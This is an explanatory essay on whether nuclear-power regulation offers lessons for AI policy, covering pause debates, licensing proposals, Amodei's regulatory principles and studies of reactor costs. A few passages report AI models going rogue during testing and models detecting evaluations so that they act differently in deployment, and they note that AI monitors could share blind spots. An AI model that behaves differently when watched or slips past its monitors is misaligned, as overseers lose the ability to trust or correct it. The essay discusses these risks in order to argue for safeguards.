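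Heninger says most of his evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, which he thinks is useful for judging a pause of 100 years but not one of 1,000. By his account, Barnett agrees that ordinary institutions might maintain a pause for 50 years, so they disagree more about longer pauses. Heninger doubts that a police state would last 1,000 years either, because any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping.

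Fifty years would be a lot of time for safety research, but one commenter said most of the people they love would die of old age in that time.

### Over-regulated reactors and a ban on AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a much stricter AI policy than most people in this debate. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. Even so, they write in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the book's online supplement, that the United States "essentially destroyed its own nuclear power industry" through onerous regulation.

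They have similar complaints about housing, medicine and hairdresser licensing. They conclude that humanity can clearly obstruct a technology, and that it would be absurd to do so with energy and medicine but not with something that would kill us all. They also suggest that anyone who worries about slower progress should let people build more nuclear plants.

So they can accept the same history of reactors as Devanney's supporters. Their disagreement with people who want light rules for AI is about how dangerous it is, which the history of nuclear power can't settle. Yudkowsky and Soares don't count the lost benefits of superintelligence against a ban, because they think nobody would survive to enjoy them. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand would see the same ban as a larger version of the mistake made with nuclear power.

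They also think a ban could be narrow, covering research into more capable AI while people kept their chatbots and self-driving cars. Some medical AI could continue under supervision. How much could continue would depend on how well governments could check what companies were using their chips for. They would like data centres to have emergency shutdown procedures, as reactors do, although they say this wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

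Yudkowsky and Soares's account of nuclear power creates a difficulty for them. If Americans regulated reactors far more than the danger justified, the episode shows that societies can stop technologies that frighten them, but those are not always the dangerous ones. People associated reactors with atomic bombs, while they associate AI with useful tools like ChatGPT. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and say the real obstacle to a ban is that people don't understand the threat.

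### Licensing AI like a reactor

The second form of the argument is that AI can be licensed, as reactors are. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above some level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. That month he and two colleagues proposed an international body for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The licensing agency's nuclear counterpart, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, decides whether a reactor is safe enough to run, while IAEA inspectors mainly check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

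Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who has worked on the safety of software in nuclear plants, wrote the Time article *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023). She was sceptical of company leaders who compared AI to nuclear technology without accepting nuclear standards of evidence. A nuclear company has to identify how a system could fail, estimate how likely each failure is, and show the regulator that its safeguards are good enough. In a technical paper the same year, she proposed that developers first define the setting in which an AI system will operate, since nobody can list the hazards of a system that people might use for anything.

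This proposal would be hard to carry out. The NRC's working goal is that a reactor should suffer serious core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate that frequency because they know roughly how often pumps and valves fail. No one has comparable data on how often AI models deceive their developers. A regulator who insisted on a number might therefore get a made-up one, or might approve nothing. Supporters of lighter regulation fear that nothing would be approved, while some supporters of a pause would welcome it.

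The most recent appeal to nuclear safety comes from David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead whose views Engadget reported in October 2026. Robinson led the drafting of the company's current framework for handling severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model releases. He resigned and explained why in The Atlantic, writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He thinks that approach is no longer good enough, and cites the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

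Robinson was mostly writing about how companies work, although the headline on Chen's report presents him as asking for regulation. He wanted to discuss something deeper than particular rules or new laws, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. His model is an industry that plans slowly and has several layers of protection, so that "the occasional and inevitable human error" doesn't lead to disaster (quoted in *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Hürriyet Daily News).

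If three layers of protection each fail one time in a hundred, and they fail independently, all three will fail together only one time in a million. The chance is higher if a single cause can disable more than one layer. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami it caused then flooded the backup generators. AI safeguards could have the same problem if, for example, a company used one model to monitor another and both had the same blind spot.

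AI also poses a testing problem that reactors don't, since reactor parts work the same way whether or not they are being inspected. Robinson warns that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested, and so may behave differently once people are using them, according to Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026).

Still, the way nuclear plants operate may be a more attractive model for AI than the way they get licences. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants and share what went wrong. Over the following decades the plants ran more of the time, so careful operation was at least compatible with producing more electricity. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening the security of its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

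### Amodei's cars, aircraft and drugs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants binding rules but starts from different examples. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he says the best comparison for now is with cars, airplanes or drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. His main model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States.

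Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release only if it found one of these four risks unacceptable. The testers could work for a government agency or for government-authorised private organisations.

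Aviation is a more encouraging example of regulation than nuclear power, because strict safety rules for aircraft didn't stop people from flying. Limiting the regulator to four dangers would also partly guard against a regulatory ratchet, since officials couldn't keep finding new reasons to refuse. They could still become stricter about what counts as an "unacceptable" risk within each of the four, much as regulators did with "reasonably" in ALARA.

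Amodei also worries about bad rules. He says Anthropic learned from its own voluntary policies that, under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of a company's compliance work can go to things that hardly matter. He also thinks drug regulators are too slow for the medicines AI will help invent, so drug regulation is a slightly odd model for him to choose.

In the essay, Amodei writes that the most powerful AI systems may soon look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He is comparing AI to bomb material, which governments guard closely, not to power stations.

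By September 2026 he wanted companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers should improve their models' capabilities less quickly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a possible law based on five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
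- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.
- Government and industry would control the pace of the most advanced AI more generally.

The government would be able to block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators of this kind.

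These proposals are closer to nuclear regulation than his earlier comparison with aircraft suggests. The NRC has long stationed its own inspectors at power plants, much as Amodei would place evaluators inside AI companies. The proposals also apply while a company is still developing a model. The incident that troubled Robinson happened during testing, so the power to block a release would have done nothing about it.

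Unlike the nuclear rules, the waiting period has a fixed length. Nobody would have to prove that a model was safe for the wait to end, so it avoids the trap that Barnett described. But the wait might end before anyone had understood the model.

Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Heninger's history is evidence only against the claim that a pause is infeasible, and mainly for one country, while Amodei worries about what other countries would do during a pause.

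*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Nuclear licensing lends some support to that suspicion, since a small company can't easily afford a review that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The plan's prospects may improve when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but the White House might not welcome a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

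## The view that the comparison misleads

Some people who know the energy industry wish AI writers would use a different example. One is Ulrik Horn, who comes from that industry and belongs to the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. Horn had heard prominent members say on at least two podcasts that nuclear power is too expensive because governments over-regulate it, and he thought they were far too sure of this.

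He worried partly that a confident slogan might put off newcomers, who often arrive from climate work and know the subject well. He argued that it takes less evidence to call a question uncertain than to answer it, and he didn't claim to know that regulation was a minor cost. He also argued that a speaker who only wants an example of over-regulation can pick a less disputed one.

### Horn's reasons for doubt

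Renewables were getting cheaper, and Horn had not seen the cost of reactors fall in any country. Even if lighter rules made reactors somewhat cheaper, he expected solar and wind to keep increasing their advantage. This is a good reason to doubt that deregulation would revive reactor construction, but it does much less to explain why construction stopped, because American orders collapsed in the 1970s, when solar and wind supplied almost no electricity.

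He also pointed out that very few people predicted the fall in solar prices, which had taught him to be humble about energy forecasts. People who missed it could also be wrong that reactors will stay expensive.

His other argument was that if rules were clearly to blame, and relaxing them were more or less harmless, he would expect the pro-nuclear lobby to say so loudly. He relied on *Nuclear Energy*, a LessWrong post by Scheuer and Hobbhahn, two non-specialists who had spent about 50 hours on the subject. They found that most reports, from supporters and opponents of nuclear power alike, didn't mention over-regulation as a major problem. Industry documents did mention strict standards, but as proof that reactors are safe.

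But the nuclear industry needs people to accept living near its plants, so it has a reason to keep quiet if it wants fewer safety rules. Isabelle Boemeke, who campaigns for nuclear power, makes a similar point in Clearer Thinking's *Why aren't we relying on nuclear power?* (2025). She says that when advocates talk about dismantling the NRC, ordinary people hear that nobody will regulate the plant down the road. The lobby's silence is therefore fairly weak evidence about costs.

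One commenter argued against Horn using his own source, Scheuer and Hobbhahn, who report that reactors used to be cheaper and that their cost still varies a lot between countries. Since the physics is the same everywhere, the commenter inferred that lighter regulation would make reactors much cheaper. Scheuer and Hobbhahn also thought safety rules could probably be drastically looser without doing meaningful harm, and they suggested reforms much like Devanney's.

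The commenter's evidence rules out the idea that reactors are inherently expensive, but it doesn't show that regulation makes them expensive, because countries differ in other ways too. Boemeke points out that France had one government-led utility, which built the same design repeatedly and finished 57 reactors in 15 years, while American utilities each chose their own design and built only one or two reactors. The figures may also be unreliable. Scheuer and Hobbhahn warn that China and South Korea have an incentive to make their costs look low because they want to sell reactors abroad.

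Horn thought the only way to settle the safety question was to go through the rules one at a time, asking what each had cost, why regulators had introduced it, and who would get hurt without it. He said you could also make wind power cheaper by relaxing safety, but more workers would die putting up turbines, and most people would think that reckless.

### Ackva's reply

Since 2020, Johannes Ackva has led the climate work at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving. He was once an anti-nuclear activist and now funds pro-nuclear work. Horn had mentioned him as an expert, so Ackva replied to say where they agreed and where they probably disagreed.

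He agreed that effective altruists can be reflexively pro-nuclear. He put this down to assumptions that regulation is bad, technology is good and environmentalists get everything wrong, which he thinks the movement has picked up from Silicon Valley libertarianism. He said that anyone who goes on a podcast and names regulation as the main culprit should know the history pretty well.

But he also thinks the evidence strongly suggests that over-regulation was a significant driver of cost, and that anti-nuclear activists pursued it as a deliberate strategy. In his view the movement did a great deal of damage in other ways too:

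- It attached a social stigma to nuclear power.
- It blocked new designs. Ackva's example is Senator John Kerry's opposition to the Integral Fast Reactor, an experimental American design.
- It put the industry on the defensive, so that companies stopped innovating.
- It pushed nuclear power out of the conversation about clean energy in favour of solar and wind, which suited people who liked small, local technology.

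In his account, activists were only one cause. Demand for electricity flattened, so utilities had less need for huge new plants. America had many separate utilities, which made it hard for anyone to get good at building reactors. Governments later deregulated electricity markets, so companies could no longer count on a price for their power and had trouble borrowing the billions needed to build a plant. The public also confused nuclear power with nuclear war.

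Horn said he agreed with most or all of this, so very little disagreement remained. Both he and Ackva think regulation was one of several causes, though Ackva is more confident that it was a big one. Heninger left open whether activists had tightened the rules on purpose. Ackva is more confident that they had, but his reply didn't include the documents or testimony that would settle the question.

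### About thirty countries and too many causes

Ackva also explained why this argument is so hard to settle. Perhaps 30 countries have a nuclear history worth comparing, and they differ in their fuel reserves, politics, electricity markets and much else, so several explanations will always fit the evidence.

He suggested that causes may work only in combination. Perhaps France kept building because it depended on imported energy, had lived through two oil crises, had a centralised government *and* was already a nuclear power. Perhaps America stalled because it had flattening demand, scattered utilities, a trend towards deregulated markets *and* anti-nuclear activists.

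If we treat those as seven yes-or-no conditions, there are 128 (2⁷) possible combinations, and thirty countries can cover fewer than a quarter of them. To isolate the effect of activists, a researcher would want two countries that differ on that condition but match on the other six, and there may be no such pair. The countries also aren't independent, since Chernobyl and Fukushima frightened people in all of them at once.

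It is hard to say what "mainly regulation" means when several causes act together. If America's stall needed all four of Ackva's conditions, removing any one of them would have prevented it. An opponent of regulation could say that the reactors would have been built without the activists and their rules, and an economist could say the same about flat demand. Both would be right, so their shares of the blame wouldn't have to add up to 100%.

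In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ackva made a similar point about why climate politics has changed. "We only have one world history to observe," he said, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

This doesn't make every explanation equally good. Dates can rule out some of them. Most of the American states that opened their electricity markets to competition did so in the 1990s, so deregulation can't have caused the collapse in orders twenty years earlier, though it may have helped prevent a recovery. Researchers can also study a single country, by tracking what individual plants cost as the rules changed or by reading what activists and regulators wrote at the time. Nearly everyone in this debate argues from a comparison between France and America at some point, and the small number of countries is mainly a problem for that kind of argument.

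### Horn's test of the analogy

Horn came back to the subject after hearing Boemeke's interview, which he recommended as a corrective. By then he was bothered by a particular argument about AI policy, that nuclear power was over-regulated and basically died, so AI should not be over-regulated too. Someone replied that over-regulation had played a huge part in making reactors uncompetitive, whatever the best way to revive them now. Horn conceded that he didn't know how much each setback had mattered. He then tried writing out how the same story would go for AI.

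| Step | American reactors | The same thing happening to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rules change midway | Regulators brought in new requirements after Three Mile Island while plants were under construction | Governments keep changing the rules on AI |
| Projects stop | Utilities delayed or abandoned half-built plants | Developers have to halt large training runs partway through |
| The product can't compete | Other power stations were cheaper | AI can't compete with human workers and never takes off |
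| Nobody can restart | Skilled workers retired, died or changed fields | Talented people leave, and nobody remembers how to build language models cheaply |

The top row is quite plausible. AI changes quickly, so governments that regulate it will probably have to keep revising their rules, and a serious accident might force sudden changes.

Halted training runs are possible too. Amodei's proposed law, for example, would let the government block risky training. But a developer would lose much less than a utility did. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they could pick up later from the last copy, and in the meantime they could use the same chips for something else. A half-built reactor is no use for anything, and its owner goes on paying interest. (Chips do go out of date, so a long halt would still be expensive.)

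The nuclear story differs from AI at the third step. Reactor rules added to the cost of every plant, whereas a safety review of an AI model is a single expense that a company can spread over all its users. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months of its release (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). A $300 million review before release, roughly what a reactor review can cost, would have come to $3 for each of those users. But rules about how people *use* AI can impose recurring costs. If the law required a doctor to check every answer a medical model gave, the cost would recur with each patient, and in some professions that could well make AI more expensive than the people it was meant to help.

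AI development could probably restart after a short halt. Boemeke says the American nuclear industry was effectively dead after 30 years without building a reactor, and that the builders of Vogtle 3 and 4 were learning on the spot. They ordered the wrong steel reinforcing bars, and in such a thin supply chain a wrong part can delay work by a year. Knowledge of AI is much more widespread. Firms around the world built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero, and anyone can download many models just one generation behind the best. Klyman and Piliero were comparing AI with nuclear weapons, but the contrast with power stations is similar.

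Barnett expects AI to leap forward when a pause ends, not fail to restart, because of a "compute overhang". He can't easily believe that and also believe that a paused AI industry would forget how to build models. A pause of several decades might be different. Heninger expects money and talented people to go elsewhere in that case, and some of what those people know about very large training runs has probably never been written down.

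If people mean the nuclear story literally, only the first half applies well to AI. Horn isn't sure they do, and some of their arguments don't require it. Barnett, for example, is mostly afraid of a legal ban that nobody lifts, which could happen however cheap AI was. For the general point that regulation can hold back progress, Horn prefers examples from medicine, such as vaccine development and human challenge trials. He suspects that reactors are much more path-dependent than drugs or AI, meaning that early events limit later options more. If the rules improve, a drug company can run its next trial under them, but a country that has lost its reactor builders has to train new ones first.

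### Nuclear power as insurance

Horn and Ackva agree that the best argument for nuclear power today is that reactors would provide a backup if a grid that runs mostly on renewables turns out to be very hard to build. That argument doesn't depend much on who was to blame in the 1970s.

Ackva set out the reasoning to 80,000 Hours. Damage from climate change rises faster than temperature, so 3°C of warming is much more than twice as bad as 1.5°C. A tonne of carbon avoided in a very hot future is therefore worth more than a tonne avoided in a mild one. Solar and wind must have fallen short in the very hot futures, because the world wouldn't have got so hot if they had succeeded beyond all expectations. A technology that would be useful in exactly those futures is worth more than its average effect on emissions suggests.

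Some invented numbers show how this can change a decision. Suppose renewables have an 80% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of disappointing, and that a tonne of carbon does five times as much harm if they disappoint.

| | Tonnes avoided if renewables succeed | Tonnes avoided if they disappoint | Expected tonnes avoided | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for solar | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
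| Grant for reactors | 1 | 12 | 3.2 | 12.8 |

The solar grant avoids more than twice as much carbon on average, but the reactor grant prevents more harm. If the chance of renewables falling short were 10%, solar would do better on both measures, so the comparison depends heavily on how likely you think a shortfall is.

Ackva lists several ways it might happen. Countries might not build enough transmission lines, or enough storage to hold energy from summer to winter. Only about a third of energy emissions come from things that already run on electricity, and converting the rest may be harder than people expect. Asia also has many coal plants that are too new for their owners to scrap willingly, and Founders Pledge has funded research into replacing the plants' coal furnaces with nuclear reactors or geothermal heat.

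He also thinks other donors neglect this bet. Founders Pledge's *Three simple reasons why we think pro-nuclear climate philanthropy should triple* estimates that nuclear power gets 0.1% to 0.2% of all climate philanthropy. It adds that reactors are also a hedge against climate policy losing support, because they appeal to politicians who don't care about the climate. Founders Pledge has put more than $10 million into nuclear work since 2018, so it is defending its own choices.

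The main objection is that reactors are an odd choice of insurance, because a backup should be cheap to leave idle and a reactor costs so much to build that it has to run nearly all the time to pay for itself. Scheuer and Hobbhahn think reactors are badly suited to covering the daily ups and downs of solar power, though they might help with long dark or windless spells if storage doesn't turn out cheaper. They would put much more of the money into renewables and storage. After hearing Ackva's interview, Hobbhahn concluded that he and Ackva had partly been answering different questions. He had been asking where most of the world's money should go, while Ackva was asking where the next donation would do the most good, so someone could think solar deserves most of the total and still donate to reactors.

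Horn would rather bring down the cost of small reactors than commit to big spending on nuclear plants now, especially in poor countries that also need hospitals and schools. But if Boemeke is right about lost skills, a country has to build some reactors to keep the option of building more.

Ackva himself compared this with AI. Very advanced AI may turn out to be inherently safe, he said, but people who work on AI risk concentrate on preparing for the possibility that it won't be. He added that they should be delighted if that effort turns out to be wasted.

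### What a poor fit can still teach

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of them are about bombs, arms races and treaties. Hatz sorts the works into four groups, and only one deals with safety rules for things like power stations. The researchers in that group are fairly optimistic. They treat the NRC and the aviation regulator as possible models, and borrow ideas such as compulsory reporting of accidents and near-misses. In her account of their work, Hatz doesn't mention the complaint that such rules ruined the nuclear industry.

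Critics often say that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to be useful. Hatz replies that they assume an analogy is useful only for supplying a policy to copy, and she finds three other uses.

Comparisons like this can supply concepts. Cold War strategists worked out why two countries that can destroy each other might both hold back. Some AI researchers have adapted this idea to argue that rival states might not race for superintelligence if each could sabotage the other's attempt. Another group combined a model of arms races with one of patent races and found that spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

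Analogies can also help people avoid a bad plan. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed control of atomic energy to an international body. The Soviet Union refused, on one reading because it saw the plan as a way to lock in America's lead. Countries could refuse a proposal that locked in another country's lead in AI for the same reason.

The third use of the comparison is to make radical ideas discussable. Serious people once proposed that countries surrender their most dangerous nuclear activities to an international monopoly, so proposing something similar for AI is less outlandish. A sceptic might trust this use least, because a precedent for a bold idea is no evidence that the idea is good, and the nuclear proposal failed.

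A poor analogy can still be informative if someone asks why it fails. Many researchers have considered an international inspectorate for AI modelled on the IAEA, and most conclude that a direct copy wouldn't work, because software is much harder to monitor than uranium. That led some of them to ask what made uranium controllable and whether anything in AI is similar. Advanced chips are the best candidate, since they are physical objects that few companies can make. They are still an imperfect match, because they don't give off radiation for an inspector to detect, and a finished model can be copied without them.

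Hatz also reports a warning from the researchers she reviewed that nuclear history happened only once and nobody can rerun it with one thing changed. This is a more extreme version of Ackva's problem with 30 countries. It matters less for Horn's question, because he compared each part of the nuclear story with what we know about AI and wasn't trying to predict AI's future from a single case. The failure to restart is the part that fits AI worst. It depends on where an industry keeps its skills, which a government can investigate before deciding how long a pause should last.

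## How much regulation raised the cost of reactors

AI Impacts blames increasingly strict NRC rules for a ninefold rise in the cost of American reactors between those begun in the 1960s and those begun in the late 1970s. Both sides of the AI debate rely on something like this claim. Most researchers who have studied reactor costs think regulation was a big part of the increase in the United States. But reactors also became much more expensive in France, where the rules were fairly stable, and some of the American increase came from bad management, slow work and ambitious designs.

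### How a rule becomes a cost

Construction makes up 60–80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a rule that disrupts building work can do a lot of damage. Brian Potter, who writes about the construction industry, explains how in IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). (IFP, the Institute for Progress, is an American think tank.)

If a designer knows in advance that a pipe has to pass through a steel beam, the factory can cut the hole cheaply. If a new rule requires moving the pipe after the beam is in place, somebody has to either cut the hole on site and strengthen the beam or redesign the piping. Other crews may have to stop work in the meantime, and a nuclear site can have 5,000 workers.

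The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its predecessor published guides describing acceptable ways to design and build a plant, and the number of guides grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Many of the changes applied to plants already under construction. A utility could start building before it had finished the design, and it needed a second licence to operate the plant, so it couldn't be sure that regulators would accept what it had built. Because nobody could say in advance how much work there would be, contractors often worked on "cost-plus" terms, which paid their expenses plus a fee and gave them little reason to save money.

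Paperwork slowed construction further. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, workers who found two parts in each other's way had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait for an approved drawing before they could move either part. This took days or weeks and happened thousands of times. Records showed where every foot of safety-related wire went, which reel it came from and who installed it. One estimate that IFP cites puts quality control at 23% of the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete and 41% of the cost of its structural steel. Nuclear plants use the same reinforcing bars as ordinary concrete construction, but with much more testing and documentation.

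A 1980 study of workers at nuclear sites found that each lost 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 to crowding and waiting for other crews, and almost 6 to redoing work. Regulation is to blame for only some of those hours, because while a rule change can easily cause rework, missing tools are usually a management problem.

Longer construction also makes a reactor more expensive by adding interest. Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of $5,000 per kilowatt, and its owner borrows the money at 8%, spends it in equal amounts at the end of each year and repays nothing until the plant opens. If construction takes five years, the owner spends $1,000 per kilowatt each year. The first $1,000 gathers interest for four years and grows to $1,360, the last gathers none, and the total comes to about $5,870. If construction takes ten years, the owner spends $500 each year and the total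 is about $7,240. The extra five years raise the interest from $870 to $2,240 per kilowatt for the same plant.

A delay also costs more the later it comes. Waiting a year before spending anything adds almost no interest, but if the five-year plant stood finished for a year while its owner waited for a permit, its full cost would rise by another $470. Rules can therefore raise costs more through delay than through the equipment they require. A package of rules that added a fifth to the overnight cost and stretched construction from five years to ten would raise the full cost by almost half.

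Vogtle is a real example. Potter put its overnight cost at around $8,000 per kilowatt and expected financing to nearly double that.

### Splitting up the American increase

The most detailed attempt to find out what made reactors more expensive is *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020). It tested a popular explanation, that utilities kept ordering one-off designs and so never got practice at building any of them. Starting with 107 American plants, it looked at the four standard reactor designs built most often and found that costs rose within all four. The first plant was the cheapest in three of them and among the cheapest in the fourth. This doesn't completely rule out the explanation, because plants with the same reactor could still differ in the rest of their design.

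The study then compared the cost of a common Westinghouse reactor in 1976 and 1987 across 61 items. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. These costs, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, pay for people and services that support construction rather than for the plant itself.

The study does not attribute the 72% to regulation. In 1988, the compilers of the federal cost database it used listed likely causes: the spread of safety rules and codes, the owners' reactions to them, constant redesign, inflexible quality checks, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Nearly all of these have some connection to regulation, but the compilers didn't estimate how much any of them added to costs.

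Eash-Gates and colleagues break down the cost increase for one part of the plant, the containment building, which is the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. The cost of building it more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of that increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on site, and about 30% to research and development, including new designs. They attribute the remaining 40% to workers getting less done because of problems that rules didn't directly cause, such as poor supply of materials.

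Potter cites this study as showing that regulation caused at least 30% of the increase in the cost of plants between 1976 and 1988. This greatly overextends the finding, because the 30% applies to the containment, whose direct cost is only 3–4% of the cost of a plant. Regulation may have caused more than 30% of the increase in the containment's cost, since safety was one reason for the new designs and the researchers accept that rules may have indirectly lowered morale and productivity.

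The largest single change after 1987 shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Westinghouse's new reactor, the AP1000, can cool itself in an emergency by letting air flow between its steel shell and the concrete around it. With that gap, the two layers could no longer support each other, so the steel had to be five times as thick. Westinghouse wanted the plant to be simpler and easier to build as well as safer, so it isn't clear whether to count the extra steel as a cost of safety.

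The figures on productivity are probably better evidence about regulation. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that nuclear workers installed per hour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete by half. Productivity in American construction as a whole fell by only about 14%. The steepest drop in nuclear work came between 1979 and 1980, just after the accident at Three Mile Island. Managers across the country are unlikely to have become much worse at their jobs in the same year, so the new requirements after the accident are the more likely cause.

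For earlier years, IFP cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% increase in the cost of a plant, or a factor of 2.76, to new regulation between the late 1960s and mid-1970s. That leaves a factor of about 3.3 in AI Impacts' ninefold rise unexplained. Some of that was probably regulation too, because the ninefold rise includes reactors begun later in the 1970s, many of which were unfinished when the accident led to more rules.

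But other estimates from the same period differ. An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, said that changes in the 1970s had roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the volume of most materials had risen by only 25–50%. In either case, labour probably explains more of the increase in cost than materials do. Between 1976 and 1988, labour costs rose by 18.7% a year, to almost eight times their starting level, while material costs rose by 7.7% a year. More than half of the labour bill went to engineers, supervisors, inspectors and other professionals.

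American plants also varied widely in cost and construction time under the same regulator, the NRC. The Cato Institute reports that overnight costs rose by 50–200% among the 51 reactors that utilities finished after Three Mile Island. Yet one of them, St. Lucie 2 in Florida, took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power. The NRC's rules therefore can't have made a slow, very expensive project inevitable.

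Some of the added cost was worthwhile, so a study can show that rules raised costs without showing that there were too many rules. Early designers ignored earthquakes until a utility proposed building a reactor at Bodega Bay, near the San Andreas fault, and they underestimated tornadoes. Experts also thought a meltdown was extraordinarily unlikely, but one happened at Three Mile Island when the industry was still fairly young.

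Potter still concludes that constantly shifting regulation drove most of the increase in American reactor costs. A reader might reply that the changes to the rules mattered more than the rules themselves, since a strict rule doesn't force builders to redo work if everyone knows about it before construction starts.

### Rising costs under stable rules

France is a good test of that reply because its national utility, EDF, mostly saved design changes for the next order. EDF's chief executive said that when an engineer had a clever idea, the company would save it for the next series, "but right now, we change nothing". If unstable rules and scattered utilities were the only causes of rising costs, French reactors should not have become much more expensive.

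French reactors became more expensive to build, according to Grubler's *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009), the basis for his journal article *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010). France kept its reactor costs secret for decades, and the records the government released around 2000 gave yearly spending for the whole programme, not the cost of each reactor. Grubler therefore estimated costs from the dates when construction of each reactor began and ended. He assumed that spending on a reactor peaked midway through construction, and divided each year's total spending by the capacity under construction that year. He ran 24 versions with different assumptions.

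His best estimate is that the inflation-adjusted cost rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 4,200 francs per kilowatt in 1974 to 14,500 for the last four reactors. The average building time doubled, from 63 months for the first six reactors to 126 months for the last four.

Grubler doesn't think safety rules explain much of the rise in French reactor costs. The later designs were safer, but he says safety was never the main reason for the changes. EDF wanted bigger reactors because it expected them to be cheaper per kilowatt. French manufacturers wanted to replace American parts with their own, and the atomic energy agency wanted an entirely French design. These aims led to the last series, which had serious technical problems. EDF had also ordered too many reactors, so it slowed construction to keep its skilled workers employed.

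In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2015), Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used figures that the French national auditor published in 2012. They found that earlier studies had exaggerated the increase in costs, and that costs fell as EDF built more reactors of the same size and type. This fits most of Grubler's explanation fairly well. EDF got better at building each model, then lost some of the benefit by moving to a larger one.

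French reactor costs probably rose by between two and three and a half times without the kind of regulatory upheaval that occurred in the United States. This suggests that part of the American increase would have happened anyway, because American utilities were also ordering bigger and more complicated plants. The comparison doesn't show how large that part was, since no one knows how French costs would have changed with American designs and managers.

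### A quarrel over seven countries

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) thought that researchers had paid too much attention to France and the United States. For *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, they collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors, 58% of all those ever built, in France, the United States, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. Costs had risen much less in most of these countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they had fallen. The three concluded that there was "no inherent cost escalation trend" in nuclear technology. Nordhaus went further in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* and said the dramatic increases had happened only in the United States.

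They didn't try to calculate how much of any increase came from regulation. In its summary, their institute lists stable rules among the things that seem to keep costs down, along with standard designs, large plants, several reactors on one site and a single developer.

Three researchers whose earlier work they had criticised wrote a harsh response. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, made four main objections:

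- Overnight costs leave out interest.
- The French figures omit €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, and with interest the true total is €106 billion instead of €73 billion.
- Small demonstration reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s were expensive and very different from later ones, so including them makes the long-run trend look better than it was.
- In the modern era, costs fell only in South Korea, and those figures came from the country's nuclear utility without an independent audit.

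They also complained that they couldn't check the data. The Breakthrough Institute now offers it for download, which deals with that complaint.

The first objection, that the figures leave out interest, is right for anyone who wants to know what reactors cost, but its implications for regulation are less clear. If rules delay a plant, some of the interest that builds up during the delay is a cost of regulation, so leaving interest out can hide some of that cost. Supporters of deregulation therefore have as much reason as opponents of nuclear power to want interest included.

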